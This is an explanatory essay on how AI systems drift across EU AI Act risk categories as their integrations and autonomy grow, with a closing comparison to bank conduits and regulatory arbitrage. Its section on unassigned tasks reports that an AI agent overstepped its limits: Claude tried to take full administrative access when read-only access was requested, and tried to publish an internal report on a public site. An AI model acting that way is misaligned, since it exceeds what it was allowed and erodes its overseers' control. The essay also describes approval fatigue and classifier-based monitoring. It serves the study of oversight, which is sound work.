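# How AI systems drift across governance categories as their autonomy grows

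## What it means to regulate AI by category

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems, firms or activities into *categories*, each with its own set of duties. A program that ranks job applicants may need documentation, testing and human oversight before a company can sell it, while a spam filter needs none of these. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

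Regulating AI by category lets a legislator match the burden to the risk. Most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, so it would waste effort for a public authority to examine every product and write duties to fit. That approach would also be slow and expensive, and firms could not foresee the result. With categories, a firm can work out its duties before it builds anything because, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the legislator has assessed the risk in the abstract and set the levels in advance. This predictability is limited because the criteria are often abstract too, so providers and deployers still have to judge part of the concrete risk for themselves.

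Categories also help regulators choose where to look, since they have too few staff to inspect a whole market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, reports that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025. Germany's draft law planned 100 full-time posts for its national authority.

The price is crudeness: any category will fit some of its members badly. How much that matters depends on how the rule-maker builds it. Take a rule that puts stricter duties on software for ranking job applicants. To work, it needs four parts:

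- a *trigger*, the fact that, once true, puts a system into the category with stricter duties (here, that the software ranks applicants);
- a moment at which someone checks the trigger, such as before the first sale, once a year or after every major update;
- a party who does the checking, which could be the seller, the customer, an independent assessor or a public authority;
- a way to reopen the answer if it was wrong, or has stopped being right.

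A rule can look complete without the last of these, and for a product that never changes it nearly is.

### Models, systems and the parties responsible

AI law often distinguishes between a *model*, which is the trained network, and a *system*, which is the product built around it, with its interface, tools and permissions. GPT-3.5 was a model, and the original ChatGPT was a system that ran on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

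The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters because the law puts different duties on each. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, but the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model, where the ban could not remove it. Their review of academic papers and official documents also found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", which suggests that regulators have thought more about products than about the models inside them.

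EU law also distinguishes between the people and firms that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

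The provider also determines a system's *intended purpose*. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system's category can therefore depend partly on what its seller has written about it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a corporate assistant whose intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. If staff elsewhere in the company start using it for something else, that use is separate from its intended purpose.

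### Agents, integrations and autonomy

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human involvement. Most agents depend on *integrations*, which are connections that let an AI system read from or act on another service, such as email, a database or a payment system. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, describes how this usually works. A language model breaks the user's request into steps. When a step needs an outside service, the model writes a request to that service's programming interface, processes the result and selects the next action. Standards, above all the Model Context Protocol from the AI company Anthropic, give models and outside services a common way to connect.

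*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system acts without a person approving each step. An email assistant that drafts replies for someone to send has little autonomy. The same assistant has more if it has permission to send the replies itself, even though the model has not changed.

EU law sets a low bar for autonomy. The AI Act's definition of an AI system requires some autonomy, but under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a system that waits for a person to type in its inputs still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. This test distinguishes AI from manually operated software, but not chatbots from agents. Under the guidelines, the level of autonomy is important when a provider designs human oversight, but a high level does not by itself make a system high-risk under the Act.

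The Act also has no legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of systems and models already cover them, so the existing rules apply, but it calls this view preliminary. A 2026 amendment to the Act lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the kinds of system that an assessment body may be authorised to assess, but the entry creates no duties for agents.

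Such a category would be hard to write anyway, because definitions still differ. Darous reports that a February 2026 study by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, identified around ten definitions. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of that study, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over extended periods, and uses "AI agent" for the simpler case. Unlike its British counterpart, Spain's data protection authority makes language models part of its definition of an agent.

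Companies also disagree about what counts as an agent. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared their definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and learning, and found that autonomy was the only one they all required. Yet IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey's description suggests that a customer-service chatbot is a rudimentary agent. The brief warns that a vendor can sidestep scrutiny by marketing a powerful tool-using system as a simple assistant. Its subject is American defence procurement, but vendors would be tempted to do the same under any rule triggered by the label "agent".

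### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act has four risk levels for systems and a separate layer for *general-purpose models*, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

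| Part of the Act | What falls into it | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems | AI in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | Mandatory requirements, including risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
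| Transparency duties | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for some older content generators |
| Minimal risk | Every other system | No mandatory requirements; voluntary codes of conduct | Not applicable |
| General-purpose models | Models with broad abilities, whatever product they end up in | Duties on the model's provider, and further ones if the model poses "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

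The EU AI Act's categories overlap. One product can be high-risk, be subject to transparency duties and run on a general-purpose model, with a different company responsible for each layer. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the minimal-risk level covers whatever the other levels leave out. A use that legislators did not foresee therefore starts with the lightest regulation.

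The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the high-risk dates, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for the Act had appeared.

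Under a transitional rule in the amendment, high-risk systems released before the new dates come under the Act's high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

For high-risk systems, the Act supplies all four parts of a working category. The trigger is a type of product or an intended use. The provider checks it before release and doesn't need a regulator's approval, and an outside assessor is involved only in limited circumstances. The Act also allows the answer to be reopened. A national authority can re-examine a system that its provider classed as not high-risk, and a "substantial modification" after release can require a new assessment. The European Commission explains that the lists of high-risk uses can also be reviewed as uses evolve.

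This leaves much of the judgement to firms, and it is not easy. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners using a web tool to classify AI systems, notes that earlier analyses had already found that the scheme is complex and requires specialist expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an exercise by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. That exercise dates from March 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the figure is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of the error rate to expect now.

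### A category fixed at release

Triggers for stricter duties come in three kinds. A *function-based trigger* depends on what the system is used for, such as ranking job applicants. A *capability-based trigger* depends on what the underlying model can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it. A *deployment-based trigger* depends on how the system is set up and used, including its permissions, its autonomy, and how many people use it or are affected by it.

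Whichever kind of category a rule uses, someone usually checks it at release, and the tool then keeps changing. By Darous's account, ChatGPT was only a language model in November 2022. Under the same name, it gained web browsing in March 2023, memory from February 2024, and, in June 2025, support for the Model Context Protocol, which opened up a much wider range of outside applications. These additions may or may not have changed its legal position, but an assessment of the 2022 version would have missed most of what the 2025 version could do. *Category drift* here means a change in what a deployed system does, or in how freely it acts, that leaves its assigned category out of date.

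Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to three assumptions they find underlying the Act. One is that an assessor can define a system's boundary at deployment and examine what is inside it. But much of an agent's risk comes from the tools it can use, which are outside that boundary and are often made by firms that are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

The Act also treats risk as fairly stable, so that an assessment made before release stays valid afterwards. But an agent can gain new permissions that have little to do with its stated purpose, which raises the risk without changing its duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate how much the setting matters with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000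 and gave away a games console when it was installed at the *Wall Street Journal*. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the comparison is still useful because the setting changed between the two trials while the system stayed the same.

The remaining assumption is that roles are clear and that each party knows and controls its own part. But a model's provider cannot foresee every combination of tools that customers will attach to the model, and the deployer, who sees the combination, may know little about the model's weaknesses.

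These assumptions are an interpretation of the Act; no article states them. The provisions for reopening a classification show that the drafters did expect some change. Gardhouse and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act applies to agents, but doubt that duties designed for more static products suit them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) extends the criticism beyond agents. It argues that a model with low risk on its own can produce high-risk outcomes once it becomes part of a larger decision process, and that firms learn to split up or rebrand systems to stay below a regulatory threshold. These arguments concern the design of the rules and cannot yet be tested against enforcement, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

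## How a deployed tool changes category

A tool already in use can drift out of its category in six ways, and several can apply to the same tool: someone gives it a new integration or wider permissions; people stop approving its actions one by one; users find a new purpose for it; its provider replaces the model; someone feeds its output into another system; or, if the tool is an agent, it takes up a sensitive task that nobody assigned to it. These ways differ in who acts, how much the technology changes, and whether anyone has a reason to review the tool's category.

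### One assistant in six stages

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives a short example in its advice to companies on the EU AI Act. A team changes the use of a document summariser by connecting it to the team's hiring records and asking it to rank applicants. The version below spreads that change over several stages at an invented company.

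| Stage | What the assistant does | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Summarises documents that staff paste into it | Starting point: it has access only to the pasted text |
| 1 | Also reads email and shared files | An administrator adds read access to mailboxes and folders |
| 2 | Also reads hiring records, and compares applicants when staff ask | An administrator connects the recruitment database; recruiters type a new kind of request |
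| 3 | Ranks applicants and drafts rejections; a person approves each | The HR team writes standing instructions and gives the assistant permission to send email after approval |
| 4 | Sends rejections and books interviews unprompted | An administrator removes the approval step, adds calendar access and lets each new application start the process |
| 5 | Does the same work, with somewhat different results | The provider replaces the model; connections, permissions and instructions stay as they were |

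The model and the product's name stay the same from Stage 0 to Stage 4. The assistant first gains access to more data, from pasted text to mailboxes to personal records, and then the freedom to act on what it reads.

An engineer and a job applicant would disagree about which stages are big changes. Stage 1 takes new connections, new credentials and perhaps a security review, but makes little difference to applicants. Stage 2 adds one more read-only connection, and a sentence that a recruiter types is the part that matters to applicants. Stage 4 uses the same ranking as Stage 3, but a rejection now reaches the applicant before any employee has read it.

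At Stage 5, the new model may give more or less weight to, say, a gap in a CV than the old one did. This can change which applicants near the cut-off pass, though nothing looks different from inside the company. A real company might skip stages, take them in another order, or start at Stage 4 with a ready-made recruitment agent.

### A new integration or a wider permission

An agent's integrations limit what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this limit the agent's "action space" and distinguishes it from the agent's autonomy. ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on the Drive tool, gives it a browser and a password, or lets it run code with an access token.

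Those alternatives show why a list of integrations can understate what an assistant can access. Unlike a Drive connector, which opens one service, a browser opens every service the user can log in to. So the invented company could reach Stage 2 without connecting the recruitment database, if a logged-in recruiter tells the assistant to read the page.

Widening the permissions on an existing connection can matter as much as adding a new connection. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from a draft European cybersecurity standard, in which an agent that handles email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. A company that grants all three permissions to save trouble later has already made the technical change that Stage 3 needs, although nothing visible happens until someone writes instructions for the agent to use them.

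An administrator, an employee or the provider may add the integration, and outside developers often build one before the provider does. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar connector that a developer published in December 2024. Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August 2025. Before their provider added one, users who wanted the connection had to install software that the provider had not supplied and that their employer may not have known about.

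This route usually leaves a trace, because someone has to log in, click or sign. But the screen they see is about security: which account, which data and for how long. Nothing in the process prompts them to ask whether the tool still belongs in its category.

The Agentic AI Foundation advises companies to recheck a tool's classification whenever they change its purpose, model, instructions, data access, tools or affected users. This is sensible, but a company that followed the advice literally would be rechecking all the time.

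### Fewer approvals

Autonomy can grow because someone changes a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its main individual and team plans would run in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

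Here the provider made the change and told people about it. Users who had not chosen a default saw a notice in the product, those who had fixed their own setting kept it, and administrators of large corporate accounts got time to review the switch. This version of the route therefore prompts someone to look at the change, but they look at convenience and security, and the person who reads the notice may not know that the tool has a legal category.

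Habit can have the same effect even when no settings change. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

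An experiment supports this. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its own new default. The testers were also working on a practice project with nothing of their own to lose, so professionals at work may be more careful. The practice project doesn't explain the drop during a session as easily, because the testers were working on it from the start.

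At Stage 3, the recruiter approves every rejection, but after the first two hundred, each approval may take only a second. The records still describe Stage 3, with a named person behind every decision, but for applicants the process is close to Stage 4. Because nobody has changed a setting, nothing prompts a review.

Fewer human approvals do not necessarily mean more harm, since by Anthropic's figures the classifier caught far more than people did. The effect depends on what the automated check is designed to catch. A classifier that checks for deleted databases and leaked passwords would let a polite rejection email through.

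### A new use for the same tool

A deployed tool can change category without any technical change. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that someone buys for cleaning and that becomes an elderly person's main companion. Only the robot's owner could say when this happened.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes a hypothetical company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees, including those in HR. Recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. In a similar example set at a university, teachers use the assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers against those solutions themselves.

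These cases are awkward because each request is a small step from the one before. A recruiter asks for a summary of one CV, then a table of twelve, then a column for relevant experience, then the three strongest candidates. None of these requests feels like giving the software a new purpose.

The design of chat products adds to the difficulty. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a single chat window can cover everything from answering a question to acting on websites. Users may not foresee which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

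Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how quickly a tool's uses can shift. The study used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from around 235,000 people, by their main purpose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share for operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 percent.

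Within seven months, a fifth of the sessions in a coding tool were for producing documents or analysis. The figures do not separate existing users who changed their habits from new users who brought different work. They also do not show which uses were sensitive, because a sales forecast and a ranking of employees would both count as data analysis.

Few people are well placed to notice a new use. An employer may know how many licences it pays for but little about what staff type. A provider can study its traffic in bulk, as Anthropic did, but does not usually know the setting in which an answer will be used. Users know how they are using the tool, but they see it simply as convenient.

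### A different model behind the same interface

At Stage 5 the provider makes the largest technical change of any stage, although the customer's screens look the same. CERRE describes a case of this kind, in which the vendor of a recruitment system swaps in a newer general-purpose model and the system's accuracy changes markedly.

Customers do not always know which model a product uses. HubSpot's agent builder selects the model automatically, according to Staufer and colleagues. Nine of the 30 products in their survey let users choose among models from several providers, so customers can change the model themselves, perhaps to save money.

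A stronger model can also do more with the permissions it inherits. Stein distinguishes what an agent can reach, which depends on its tools, from how complicated a goal it can pursue, which depends largely on the model and its memory. Customer-service agents on older models such as GPT-4 typically handle simple requests one at a time, while newer models can sustain a long research project. An older model told to "keep the hiring process moving" might have sent one reminder email. A newer one could take twenty actions, all within permissions that an administrator granted when the agent wasn't capable of that many.

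Better results also change how people supervise a tool. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Other things changed in those months, including the product, so the model alone does not explain these shifts. Still, a model upgrade may well lead to fewer manual approvals a few weeks later, without anyone intending it.

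Either side could start a review, but the provider may not know that this customer uses the assistant to reject applicants, and the customer may not know that the model has changed.

### Systems chained together

Suppose the Stage 1 assistant writes a one-paragraph summary of every CV that arrives by email, and the company's IT department sends those summaries to a separate product that scores applicants. The assistant still only summarises documents. But the scoring product never receives anything the summary leaves out, so the assistant's choice of what to mention has become part of a hiring decision.

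Whoever connects the systems causes the change in category, and this is often neither vendor. Each product remains as its provider released it. Later updates to one system can also affect another. In a hospital that CERRE describes, an update to one system's risk scores disrupts the alarm thresholds of a second system that nobody has modified. Bristows, a law firm, adds that when agents hand tasks to one another, no person sees the intermediate steps.

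Systems can form a chain without anyone designing it. Six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run agents that start automatically after an event, such as a new email or a change in a database. If one system writes to a database and an agent elsewhere in the company starts when that database changes, the two form a chain. Six of the products, all of them business platforms, supported a standard for direct communication between agents.

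A category review can miss a change in the combined system because each owner can truthfully report that their own part has not changed. Unless someone is responsible for the whole system, nobody has a reason to ask what it now does.

### A task that nobody assigned

The other routes require some action by a person, even if it is only clicking without reading. An agent can also move into sensitive work by itself, as a step towards some other goal. CERRE says that an agent with access to systems across an organisation may carry out activities in a sensitive area even though no one deployed it for them.

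Suppose a manager asks the Stage 1 assistant to reduce 300 unread emails to the ones that need an answer today. Some of the emails are job applications, so in sorting the inbox the assistant also ranks applicants. It does this even though the manager asked for a tidy inbox and the provider sold a tool for summarising and searching documents.

Nannini and colleagues call the general pattern "emergent behavioral drift". An agent may find uses for its tools that the provider did not foresee, combine several tools to go beyond its documented purpose, or build up a memory across sessions that gradually alters how it works. They distinguish this from an agent choosing among documented tools, which its provider has tested, and from an agent continuing to train after release through a mechanism its provider chose to build in. Bristows warns that the three kinds of change can look identical from outside.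 Distinguishing them requires a record of the agent's tools, memory and permissions over time.

There is some evidence that agents exceed their instructions. Anthropic's article on auto mode lists three cases from inside the company. In one, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped both. In each case, Claude used excessive means to do an assigned software task, and neither case put a tool into a different legal category. The argument that agents could drift into hiring, lending or medical decisions so far rests on what their access would allow, not on documented cases.

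### How fast autonomy is growing

The most detailed measurements of autonomy come from Anthropic, which can observe the use of its own product directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and a sample of about one million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent that one of Anthropic's customers built on its models.

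The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent began work until it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a rush of new users and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

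Turn length increased smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, autonomy can keep rising for some time without any new model, as users relax their oversight. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model does the same work in less time and would appear less autonomous.

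People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That fits the numbers, but part of the rise may have more ordinary causes. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change a setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions are also heavy users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Code is also easy to test, and Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing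 it.

Tool calls from customers' agents show the same pattern. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifying model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none.

By mid-2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed, and in August the default changed. Figures on automatic approval from the winter of 2025–26 are therefore probably too low now.

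Anthropic's data cover one company's models, while the AI Agent Index covers more products in less depth. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates, kept 30 widely used general-purpose agents, and recorded 45 pieces of information on each from public sources, without testing how the products behave. They rated autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants rated 1 to 3 and browser agents 4 to 5.

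Business platforms had two autonomy ratings. An agent operates at level 1 or 2 while someone is configuring it, and often at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Anyone who assigns the governance category during design therefore assesses the product when it is least autonomous.

In June 2026, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition and listed rising autonomy among its findings. Autonomy is probably rising, but the Index is weak evidence for it. Its data are a snapshot as of 31 December 2025, and the 2024 edition used different inclusion criteria, so comparing the two does not reliably show a trend. A firmer finding is that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, so a customer who wanted to reconsider a tool's category would often have little information to use.

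### How fast integrations are growing

Most of the data on integrations come from MCP, which 20 of the 30 products in the Index supported. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP repositories, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model's sorting 81 percent of the time.

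Stein estimated use by matching about a fifth of the servers that supply these tools to monthly download figures. Tools that act rose from 27 percent of use to 65 percent over sixteen months, mainly because general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, were popular. These made up 14 percent of the tools but 45 percent of the downloads. A list of integrations is least informative when it includes tools of this kind.

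Most of this activity is far from the sensitive uses that regulators list. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Financial transactions were a small but fast-growing exception.

Newer figures indicate that growth has continued, and probably quickened:

- The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, after they more than doubled in a single month.
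- Developers now download the protocol's software kits over 700 million times a month, against roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to an Anthropic statement that Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports. Claude alone has more than 10,000 connectors.
- Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 2,500 contributors to the project since its launch.

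The ChatGPT figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret, because the Foundation compares August with January without giving the number of calls in either month. Downloads are also an imprecise measure. Stein notes that they count installations rather than use, and that they miss the ready-made connectors that ordinary users switch on inside a chatbot. Those connectors would move an office assistant from Stage 0 to Stage 1.

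### The number that is missing

None of these sources measures how often a deployed tool changes category. To do that, a researcher would need to follow the same deployment over time and know its starting category, what people came to use it for, and whom the results affected.

Stein recorded each server on a single date and did not track changes to it. The growing share of tools that act could therefore come entirely from new products, not from changes to existing ones. Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and does not see the products they build around its models. The AI Agent Index deliberately leaves out specialised agents, so it would not include a dedicated recruitment agent.

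More autonomy and more integrations are not in themselves category drift. A coding agent that works alone for 45 minutes is still a coding agent. A tool can also change category without any change in its autonomy or integrations, as when a recruiter starts pasting CVs into a Stage 0 assistant.

Available risk measures would not reliably catch such a case either. Anthropic had Claude score individual tool calls by how much harm could follow if something went wrong, and judged only 0.8 percent of actions irreversible. Opening a file of applications and returning a ranked list is reversible and might well score low, even though the list may decide who gets an interview. The analysis also drops any group of similar actions with too few calls or customers, so the results might not include a handful of companies that had begun to rank applicants this way.

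## Why financial activity moved to less regulated firms

No one has counted how often AI tools outgrow their legal categories, but economists have studied a similar process in finance for decades. Financial law also works by category. A firm that takes deposits is a bank, so it must hold capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), keep assets it can sell quickly, and let supervisors examine its loans. A *nonbank* lends or provides other bank-like services without being regulated as a bank. The *regulatory perimeter* is the line between the firms or activities that a body of rules covers and those it does not.

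Since the 2008 financial crisis, a large share of American lending has moved from banks to less regulated firms. Some of these firms used *regulatory arbitrage*, arranging an activity to fall under lighter rules without much changing its economic substance. Others grew because customers liked their technology. Statistics on the nonbank share of lending do not distinguish between these causes. Some of the risk that seemed to leave the banks also came back to them, because banks had guaranteed or financed the firms that took it on.

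### The boundary problem

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008), written during the financial crisis, explains why activity moves to less regulated firms. A rule that really constrains firms lowers their profits, which puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside the regulatory boundary. Customers and investors then switch to those firms.

An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that a group of economists wrote during the same crisis, develops the argument. As business leaves regulated firms, they open connected businesses outside the regulatory perimeter to share in the better returns. In a crisis, frightened investors move their money from unprotected firms back to protected ones. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the crisis worse.

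Britain went through this cycle in the early 1970s. "Fringe banks" outside the official controls financed much of a property boom and failed when the market collapsed in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and the 1979 Banking Act extended regulation to all banks.

A simple inequality captures when an activity will move:

**S > C + B**

Here *S* is what a firm saves each year under the lighter rules. *C* is the yearly cost of moving, including new legal structures, new systems and lost customers. *B* is the yearly value of the benefits the firm gives up. For a bank, the most important benefit is deposit insurance, a public guarantee that lets it borrow cheaply from ordinary savers.

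Each term can change independently. A stricter rule raises *S*, and better technology can lower *C*. A panic raises *B* almost overnight because public protection becomes much more valuable, so money returns to the banks.

The inequality also explains why firms cluster just below a size threshold. If stricter duties begin at a certain size, a firm near that size can avoid them by staying slightly smaller, and it gives up little by doing so. The appendix mentions this clustering in connection with rules that regulate an activity only once it reaches a certain scale.

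According to the appendix, avoidance is partly a sign that a rule works, because a rule that regulated firms don't try to get around may be ineffective. Not every move is harmful, either. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office development, British regulators were relieved that the loans were not on British banks' books.

### Bank conduits before 2007

The clearest example of deliberate avoidance is the *conduit*, a company that a bank set up to hold assets off its own balance sheet. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied nearly all of them. A typical conduit bought mortgages, other loans and securities that would mature in three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that was mostly due within a month, and sold new paper to repay the old. By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of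 this paper outstanding.

The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted something almost as safe as cash. Banks therefore guaranteed the paper, and the capital they needed depended on the kind of guarantee:

- Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank paid investors even if the conduit's assets had gone bad. Regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself.
- Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash. American rules required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 a tenth of the normal amount.

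The table applies Acharya and colleagues' figures to a conduit with $1 billion of assets. They assume that the normal capital requirement is 8 percent and that shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage points a year more than lenders. They estimate income of about 0.1 percent of assets, based on the few banks that reported their conduit fees.

| | Assets on the bank's balance sheet | Same assets in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee |
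|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $80 million | $8 million |
| Extra yearly cost of that capital | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Yearly income | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly result | Loss of $3 million | Profit of $0.6 million |

In the inequality, *S* was $3.6 million a year. *C* was small because a conduit was little more than a legal shell. *B* was close to zero because the bank kept its deposit insurance and its guarantee made the conduit's debt safe too. The table shows that a bank had no reason to hold these assets under the normal rule. The lighter rule therefore made much of this business worth starting, rather than only moving business that already existed.

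In practice, a liquidity guarantee protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee. Contracts usually defined default as a credit downgrade below a certain grade or late payments above a certain level. Ratings and late payments tend to change slowly, while the typical commercial paper had less than a month to run, so investors could nearly always collect their money before the assets officially defaulted.

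Several findings suggest that banks' motive was to save capital. Growth stalled in late 2001, when the energy company Enron's collapse led American accounting authorities to review conduits. It resumed in 2004, after bank regulators made the lighter capital treatment permanent. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years. Banks in Spain and Portugal, which required full capital for conduits, sponsored none.

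Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks. Those with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees. Credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold, showed no such pattern. If banks had wanted conduits mainly as an investment, the pattern should have appeared for both kinds of guarantee.

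### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped renewing the commercial paper that conduits had issued. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. As the paper came due, the banks had to honour their guarantees.

Acharya and colleagues found that no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. Some with weaker guarantees had, but investors who held the conduits' commercial paper when the run began were repaid in full on 97.5 percent of it. The sponsors, mostly commercial banks, lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion.

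The loss totals are rough because conduits did not publish their losses, so the researchers assumed that the assets had lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. The split between banks and investors is much more reliable because it is based on records of which conduits defaulted.

The banks had therefore kept the risk without holding the capital normally required against it. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank would have needed 80 percent more capital to hold its conduits' assets itself. It needed a bailout eight days after the run began. Acharya and colleagues add that even the full 8 percent capital requirement would not have covered every possible loss. Its main effect would probably have been to discourage banks from setting up conduits.

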